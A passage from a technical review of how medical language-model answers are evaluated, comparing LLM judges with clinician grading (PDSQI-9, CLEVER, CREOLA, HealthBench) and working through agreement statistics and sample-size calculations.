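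Correlation and agreement need separate tests, as the safety scores show. The judge ranked the answers for safety much as the clinicians did, but its scores were 1.22 points higher on average, almost a quarter of the scale. On comprehension, it was stricter than the clinicians. The judge might be adequate for comparing two models, but a hospital that used it to require a safety score of at least 4 would let through answers that clinicians consider dangerous.

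### Removing the reference

Medical test sets with good references are expensive, so a judge that could work without them would be useful. Cardenal-Antolin et al. repeated their scoring with the same prompt minus the reference. Scores rose for every model, by 0.73 points on average, but the rise was 0.38 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.95 for Med42 v2 70B, a medical model. That 0.57-point difference is large enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

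Higher scores alone do not prove that the judge got worse, because a judge without a reference may also accept good answers that the reference leaves out. Yim and colleagues provide clearer evidence by comparing the judge's marks with doctors' marks. On the skin questions in MORQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average correlation with the dermatologists fell from 0.41 with a reference to 0.14 without one, which is lower than BLEU and ROUGE-L reached with a reference.

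The skin questions may be an especially hard case because the diagnosis depends on a photograph, and a judge that cannot interpret the photograph reliably has to get the diagnosis from the reference. In the rare-disease study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4's correlation with the specialists stayed above 0.65 without a reference. Those were common questions about diseases that have a published literature, so the judge could rely more on what it had learned in training.

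References can also be misleading. When Soni and Demner-Fushman built theirs from the patients' notes, for example, BLEU's ranking was partly reversed. An LLM judge could detect from the question that such a reference does not answer it, but only if the prompt allows the judge to depart from the reference.

MedHELM had a similar problem. Some of its references for radiology summaries contained facts from the patient's record that the models had not been given. GPT-4o mini flagged the doubtful references, and the jury's average scores were similar for flagged and unflagged ones. Bedi's team takes this as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that the references had little effect on the jury's scores, which would be a weakness on questions like the dermatologists'.

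### Higher agreement on narrower tasks

Judges have agreed with clinicians much better in some studies where the task was well defined. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini graded summaries of several clinical notes with a questionnaire that researchers had already validated with human raters. Its intraclass correlation with the human raters was 0.818. Replacing a human rater with the model did not significantly change the questionnaire's reliability. The model was also reliable when it graded summaries of patients' problems.

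*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) tested a judge on real conversations between an AI system and patients with questions about their surgery. The judge sorted answers into the same four categories as the physicians and agreed with them on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 53%. Four equally common categories would give 25%, so one category must have been much more common than the others, probably acceptable answers. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the rare categories matter most for safety, and both figures can be high even when agreement on those categories is poor.

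*Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which a GPT-4o judge scored answers to medical questions on six qualities, from 0 to 3. The study used 94 sets of questions, reference answers and system answers. With a simple prompt, the judge's scores differed from the experts' by 1.20 points on average. This error fell to 0.94 when the prompt included examples marked by experts, and to 0.62 with detailed scoring guidelines, which is still about a fifth of the scale. The researchers seem to have refined the prompt on the same 94 sets, so the error on new questions could be larger.

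Agreement with doctors also depends on which model is the judge. MORQA included Prometheus 2 7B, a small open model trained specifically to grade text. Its average correlations with the doctors' marks on the three English sets were 0.14, 0.26 and 0.20, lower than BERTScore's on every set. For factual accuracy on the skin questions, its correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.39 for Gemini.

Fewer tests of this method have used models from 2026 than its popularity would suggest. The Arabic study described earlier is one. Its judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models almost exactly as medical students did, but the answers were short and either right or wrong, which makes them the easiest kind to grade.

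### An audit on German clinical texts

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, looked for failures that may not show up in an overall agreement figure. They had six open models, with 24 to 235 billion parameters, judge texts from the university hospital in Essen that clinical experts had already rated. The models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, several versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and Google's medical model MedGemma. The models scored summaries, compared pairs of discharge summaries and checked letters to patients for errors.

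For each task, the team then asked how many decisions would change if the judge that agreed best with the experts replaced the panel:

| Task | Result of the replacement | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring a summary on one criterion | 57.2% of scores differ from the panel's | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choosing the better of two discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners change | 26.9–58.4% |
| Finding major or critical errors in letters | 10% of the errors missed | 5–18% |

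The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because a score that differs from the panel's may be off by only one point, and individual experts also differ from their panel's median. Most judges were about as close to the panel as an individual expert was on the nursing summaries, but all of them were significantly further away on the report summaries.

The direction of the errors is more worrying, because these errors would not cancel out over many summaries as random ones would. gpt-oss-120b rated the accuracy of the report summaries 0.66 points too high on average and their brevity 1.31 points too high, but it rated thoroughness too low. Together with the safety marks in HIVMedQA, this suggests that judges can be too lenient on the criteria that matter most to patients.

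### Blind spots shared by judge and model

If a medical error is common in the text used to train language models, the model under test may make it and the judge may accept it. The risk is greatest when a model judges its own answers. Cardenal-Antolin's team left GPT-4o out of their comparison because it was the judge, but all three models on MedHELM's jury were also among the nine it ranked.

A jury helps only as far as its members make different errors. Suppose that three judges' errors are equally large and that the errors of any two have a correlation c. The variance of the error in their average, as a share of a single judge's, is:

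(1 + 2c) / 3

Averaging the scores of three judges removes two thirds of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 13% if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. In the German audit, combining the judges gave no measurable improvement. Pakull and colleagues tentatively attribute this to outliers in the group, but errors shared by the judges would have the same effect.

The most direct remedy for facts that a judge might get wrong is to give it a reference from a clinician. Judges and clinicians can also miss different errors, which is a good reason to use both. In the GPT-4o study described in *Artificial Authority*, the judge flagged that an answer about asthma included drugs that are not for asthma, which the human reviewers had overlooked.

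### Preference for machine-written text

*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (2026) compared clinicians' replies to patients' messages with replies drafted by a GPT-4 system. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the system's replies the highest scores. The paper suggests that GPT-4 recognised and favoured its own style. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also preferred the system's replies on all four criteria (completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy). The system's replies may therefore have been better, or all three judges may favour the fluent, thorough style that language models share.

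Comparisons with human raters help separate these explanations. In *TN-Eval*, human raters and LLM graders disagreed in this way about which therapy notes were more faithful. In the German audit, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model-written one in 7.4%, with the rest tied. As a grader, gpt-oss-120b preferred the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model-written one in 33.7%.

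The German result is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems. A judge that made random mistakes would also move towards an even split, because the experts' choices were so one-sided. To support their conclusion, Pakull and colleagues also reversed the order of the two summaries, and all six judges switched to the model's summary more often than to the human's. However, the human's summary seems to have come first before the reversal and the model's after it, so a judge that favoured whichever text came first would produce the same pattern.

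MedHELM's results are some evidence against strong self-preference in its jury. Only the jury scored the note-generation benchmarks, and the best models on them were DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which were not jurors. Llama 3.3, a juror, came second to last. A small bias would be hard to detect in this ranking, and the jury could still prefer the style of language models in general to that of clinicians.

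### Sensitivity to the prompt and the order

The German audit also shows that a judge's choice between two summaries can depend on their order. Depending on the judge, between 17% and 34% of choices changed when the summaries swapped places. A study can correct for this fairly easily by running each comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

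The effect of the prompt's wording is harder to control. In the GPT-4o study, detailed scoring guidelines roughly halved the judge's error. In the German audit, adding rules for each score made all six judges worse at scoring summaries. Adding expert-marked examples improved scoring for three of the six judges and improved the choice between two summaries for all six. When the judges searched for errors, though, the same kind of examples raised the share found by 16.7 percentage points for one Qwen3 model and lowered it by 14.8 points for another.

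None of the judges had a single prompt that worked best on every task. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a prompt will work because it worked elsewhere, even with the same model. They have to test it on the kind of text they are studying, using answers that were not used to write the prompt.

Repeating the same request can also change a judge's verdict, which never happens with overlap scores. When the team ran the error search three times with different random seeds, the runs disagreed on 6.5% to 10.3% of text sections on average, depending on the judge. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not consistent bias.

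### Definitions that are too strict

A judge can also err by following its instructions too literally. Suppose a patient says she takes "blood pressure tablets", the doctor measures 165/100, and the note lists hypertension. A judge told that a hallucination is anything absent from the conversation would count "hypertension" as invented, although most clinicians would write the same. MedScore's verdict on recovery after wrist surgery was similar.

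In HIVMedQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro named a form of kidney disease as the most likely finding and cited the patient's African descent as one reason. The judge lowered its score for demographic bias to 3 out of 5. The diagnosis and reasoning were clinically appropriate, because this disease is more common in people of African descent. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues attribute the low score to their evaluation method.

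A strict judge may still be useful for screening. One Qwen3 model with detailed rules found 90% of the serious errors in the German letters, the highest share of any judge, while MedGemma with the same rules found 13%. But the Qwen3 model had the lowest overall agreement with the experts on this task (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect) because it flagged many passages that they considered fine. When a clinician reviews every flagged passage, these false alarms take extra time but do no harm, though they make the evaluated model look worse than it is if a study reports the flags as a hallucination rate.

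More precise categories can reduce the problem. A prompt can ask the judge to distinguish statements that contradict the source from those the source does not mention, and to decide separately whether a reasonable clinician would infer the unmentioned ones. A single mark for a broad criterion such as "accuracy" leaves these decisions to the judge. Bedi and colleagues list this as a limitation of MedHELM, which has one set of criteria per benchmark, whereas physician-written rubrics have one for each case.

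### Cost and version changes

LLM judges are slower and more expensive than word-overlap metrics but much cheaper than clinicians. o3-mini took an average of 22 seconds to grade a clinical summary, while human raters took 10 minutes. LLM judges can also grade many summaries at once.

MedHELM's free-text benchmarks contain 6,578 answers per model. Grading them with a jury of three language models cost at most $766 to $960 per model at May 2025 prices, or about 12 to 15 cents per answer. For GPT-4o mini, grading cost up to $766, while running the model on all 37 benchmarks cost $39. Across the nine models, the jury accounted for about 62% of the total bill of $11,826. Grading each answer several times, or comparing every pair in both orders, would multiply these costs.

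Companies update the models used as judges and withdraw old ones, so scores from different versions may not be comparable. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues give the exact version of GPT-4o they used, which is the minimum a study should report if others might want to repeat it. Pakull and colleagues recommend saving the model's identifier, the prompt, the random seed and the time with every verdict.

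An open model avoids part of the problem, because a hospital can keep its own copy and run it unchanged for years. Running the model locally also keeps patient data inside the hospital, which is why the German audit tested only open models. Open models may be weaker judges, although the audit did not compare them with commercial ones. When a hospital has to change judges, it can have the new one grade a fixed set of answers that clinicians have already marked. This shows whether the scoring has shifted before anyone compares new scores with old ones.

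## Grading by clinicians

Researchers test automatic metrics against clinicians' grades, so errors in those grades also distort the verdict on the metric. Clinicians grade in four main ways:

| Form | What the clinician does | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating scale | Scores several qualities of a text, often from 1 to 5 | How good the text is on each quality |
| Preference | Picks the better of two texts | Which system is better, but not whether either is good enough |
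| Error count | Marks each false or missing statement and its possible harm | How often a system makes mistakes, and how serious they are |
| Rubric | Checks an answer against a list of points written for that case | How much of what experts wanted the answer contains |

### Rating scales: PDSQI-9

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, is a questionnaire for grading summaries of a patient's earlier notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) explains how a team based mainly at the University of Wisconsin adapted it from an older questionnaire for notes that doctors write. The PDSQI-9's nine items include accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from stigmatising language. Most are scored from 1 to 5, and the rest are yes or no.

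GPT-4o and two smaller models summarised the notes of 200 patients. Some prompts were written to produce mistakes, so that the quality of the summaries would vary widely. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations. Their agreement was 0.867 by intraclass correlation but only 0.575 by Krippendorff's alpha.

The two figures describe the same agreement. The first is the reliability of the average of five physicians' scores, and the second is close to the reliability of one physician's score. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

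k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An r of 0.57 gives 0.87 for five raters. The difference matters for individual items:

| Item | Average of five physicians (intraclass correlation) | One physician (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.421 |
| Organised | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.348 |
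| Synthesised | 0.611 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.146 |

The physicians agreed much more on whether a summary was short than on whether it was accurate. Under the measurement error model from the first section, even a perfect metric would correlate with one physician's accuracy scores at only about √0.394, or 0.63. Reliability would probably be even lower for summaries from a single good model, because they would differ less in quality than the summaries in this test.

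### Preferences: CLEVER

John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models, compared its own models with GPT-4o by asking three doctors which answers they preferred. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) describes the 500 new test cases, split about evenly between four tasks. The doctors saw the models' answers in random order, without the models' names. For factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, they chose one answer, "neutral", or "none" if no answer was good enough.

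On summaries, the doctors preferred the company's small model for factuality in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%, and were neutral in 22%. In the remaining 6% or so, neither answer was acceptable. On extracting facts from notes, they preferred the small model in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. If each of the roughly 125 cases per task had one verdict, the margins of error on these leads are about 14 and 13 points, so the 22-point lead on summaries is probably real, but the 11-point lead on extraction could be chance.

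The abstract gives the results as relative figures, with doctors preferring the small model "45% to 92% more often". The 92% comes from comparing preference rates of 48% and 25% on the clinical relevance of summaries.

All three doctors judged the same 100 cases to check whether they agreed with each other. Two weeks later, they repeated a set of judgments without seeing their first answers, to check their own consistency. Preferences can be fairly consistent between people, as they were for the nurse and physician in DischargeSim (kappa 0.715).

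### Error counts: CREOLA

CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI) is a platform on which doctors mark errors in generated notes sentence by sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues used it to test GPT-4 under 18 set-ups, with 25 consultations each. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which built the platform.

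Two doctors reviewed each of the 450 notes. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
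| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often major (44% against 17%). The 84 major hallucinations in 450 notes average about one for every five notes, although the rates per sentence look small. The omission rate also depends on how people talk, because its denominator includes every sentence of the consultation, relevant or not.

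The team then graded the major errors by combining the severity of the possible injury with how often such errors occurred, information that no similarity score provides. The article gives no figure for agreement between the two doctors, so it is unclear how many errors only one of them noticed.

The counts are less useful for comparing prompts, because each set-up had only 25 notes. With a revised prompt, major hallucinations fell from four to one, which could easily be chance, and major omissions fell from 24 to ten, which is probably a real improvement. The team also refined its prompts on repeated runs of the same kind of consultation, so the best results may be somewhat optimistic.

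### Rubrics for each case: HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth from −10 to 10 points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

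For the *Cryptosporidium* question, a rubric might give 8 points for naming *Cryptosporidium* and −8 for naming another organism as the likely cause. The correct short answer would then score 8/8 (1), and the *Giardia* sentence would score −8/8 (−1). But if the rubric also gave 4 points for advice on dehydration, the short answer's score would fall to 8/12, although answering the question doesn't require advice.

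GPT-4.1, a language model, marks the answers in HealthBench. To check its marking, physicians also marked answers against 34 general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments of 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases were marked by two physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since 77% of all marks were "met", physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, which gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

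GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme, so the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This check covers the 34 general criteria and is weaker evidence about the thousands written for single cases.

By 2026, OpenAI had added *HealthBench Professional*, a harder test based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more physicians write and revise each rubric in three phases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, while answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 after an adjustment for length, according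 to Vellum, an AI software company. Because of the adjustment, this score may not be on the same scale as the other two.

A short, correct answer can miss many points on a rubric, much as it does on ROUGE recall, so the physicians' 43.7 does not mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) provides better evidence. A separate panel of physicians compared answers by physicians and models, in 3,500 reviewed responses, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion. OpenAI ran this comparison too, but it did not depend on a rubric score.

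### Cost, disagreement and fluent prose

The main cost of grading by clinicians is their time. Junior physicians took a median of about 11 minutes per PDSQI-9 evaluation, or roughly 140 hours for 779 evaluations. CREOLA paid doctors £5 per note, or about £4,500 for two readings of 450 notes, not counting the senior clinicians' time. Clinicians have to grade again whenever the prompt or model changes, which is why Croxford and colleagues consider frequent, rapid evaluation by experts impractical.

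Fatigue probably adds errors, since each PDSQI-9 evaluation required reading about 3,000 words of notes. Rested experts also contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time.

Omissions are especially hard to grade consistently because clinicians have to agree on what belongs in the text. The GPs in the consultation-note study had low agreement on omissions, with an alpha of only 0.37. In the PDSQI-9 study, physicians' scores for thoroughness varied more as the patient's notes got longer. Clinicians also differ on style, although the physicians in the PDSQI-9 study agreed well about brevity.

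A few unusually strict graders do not explain the disagreement in HealthBench. The physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the split rate. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to the individual case and interpret this share as inconsistent judgment. That overstates the inconsistency, because their model has no separate term for the answer, so the 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers. The split rate suggests that disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation.

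Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Researchers can therefore reduce some disagreement by writing fuller cases, though these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

Fluent prose could also sway graders, because a sentence with the wrong dose can read as smoothly as a correct one. Almost all the summaries in the PDSQI-9 study were easy to read, and none got the lowest score for comprehensibility, even though some prompts asked for bad summaries. Scores for comprehensibility and accuracy were nearly unrelated, but this is only weak evidence that clear writing did not sway the physicians, because comprehensibility varied so little.

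### Training, extra graders, blinding and adjudication

Training gives graders a shared understanding of what each score means. The PDSQI-9 physicians discussed three cases that senior colleagues had already graded, then practised on three more before the main study. CREOLA's doctors had to pass a quiz.

**Averaging several graders' scores for each item** reduces the effect of individual errors. By the formula above, the reliability of the accuracy score rises from 0.39 with one physician to 0.57 with two and 0.66 with three. The gain shrinks with each extra grader.

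Blinding hides which system wrote a text, and shuffling the order stops a preference for whichever text comes first from favouring one system. Blinding works less well if graders recognise a system's style. It was essential in the CLEVER study because the doctors' independence is unclear. The paper calls them external hires in one place and employees of the company in another.

Adjudication, in which another expert settles disagreements between graders, can only correct errors that at least one grader noticed. If two doctors each catch 80% of errors independently, both miss 4%. They will both miss more if some errors are hard for everyone to see. Checking each sentence against its source, as in CREOLA, should help catch these harder errors.

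### Grading a sample and automating the rest

Many studies now combine expert and automatic grading. Clinicians grade a sample, researchers check an automatic grader against it, and the grader then scores everything else. HealthBench works this way, and Asgari and colleagues propose the same for CREOLA. A sound version has these steps:

1. Write the grading instructions, and decide in advance how much agreement is enough.
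2. Draw a random sample of the answers, with enough from each model and type of question.
3. Have at least two trained clinicians grade the sample blind, settle their disagreements and report how often they agreed.
4. Use one part of the sample to adjust the automatic grader's prompt, and keep the other part for testing.
5. Compare the grader with the clinicians on the test part, separately for correct and wrong answers and for each model.
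6. If the grader passes, let it score the remaining answers, and correct the total for the errors found in step 5.
7. Repeat the check with new answers when the grader, the models or the task changes.

Skipping step 4 makes the grader look better than it is.

### How large the sample must be

If the grader agrees with the clinicians on a share p of n answers, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

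p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

To estimate an agreement rate p with 95% confidence and a margin of d on each side, researchers need about 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d² answers. If they expect 85% agreement and want a margin of 5 percentage points, they need 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or 196 answers. A margin of 10 points requires only 49, close to the 56 outputs in MedHELM's test.

However, agreement with clinicians is not enough reason to trust a grader. Suppose clinicians mark 200 test answers and find 150 correct and 50 wrong. The grader passes 22 of the wrong answers and fails eight of the correct ones, so it agrees with the clinicians on 170. It then scores the full set of 10,000 answers and marks 80% correct.

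| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 85% | 80–90% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.41–0.70 |
| Wrong answers that the grader caught | 56% | 42–70% |
| Correct answers in the full set, from the clinicians' sample alone | 75% | 69–81% |
| Correct answers in the full set, from the corrected grader | 73% | 68–78% |

The grader misses almost half of the wrong answers despite its 85% agreement. Estimating the share it catches to within 10 percentage points would require about 95 wrong answers, or a sample of 380 answers in total. If dangerous answers make up 2% of the total, the same precision for them would require a sample of several thousand, so researchers have to look for such answers deliberately and correct for this when they calculate overall rates.

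The last row lowers the grader's 80% pass rate to 73% because, on the test answers, the grader passed 164 and the clinicians passed 150, a difference of 7 percentage points. The 10,000 automatic grades narrow the margin of error only from 6.0 to 5.3 points, about as much as having clinicians grade another 50 answers would. A grader that agreed with clinicians on 95% of answers, with no bias toward passing or failing, would narrow it to about 3 points.

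These calculations assume that the answers are independent and that the clinicians' final marks are correct. If the 200 answers come from five models answering the same 40 questions, the intervals should probably be wider, and adding questions would narrow them more than adding models. At ten minutes per answer, two clinicians who each grade all 200 answers would need about 67 hours in total.
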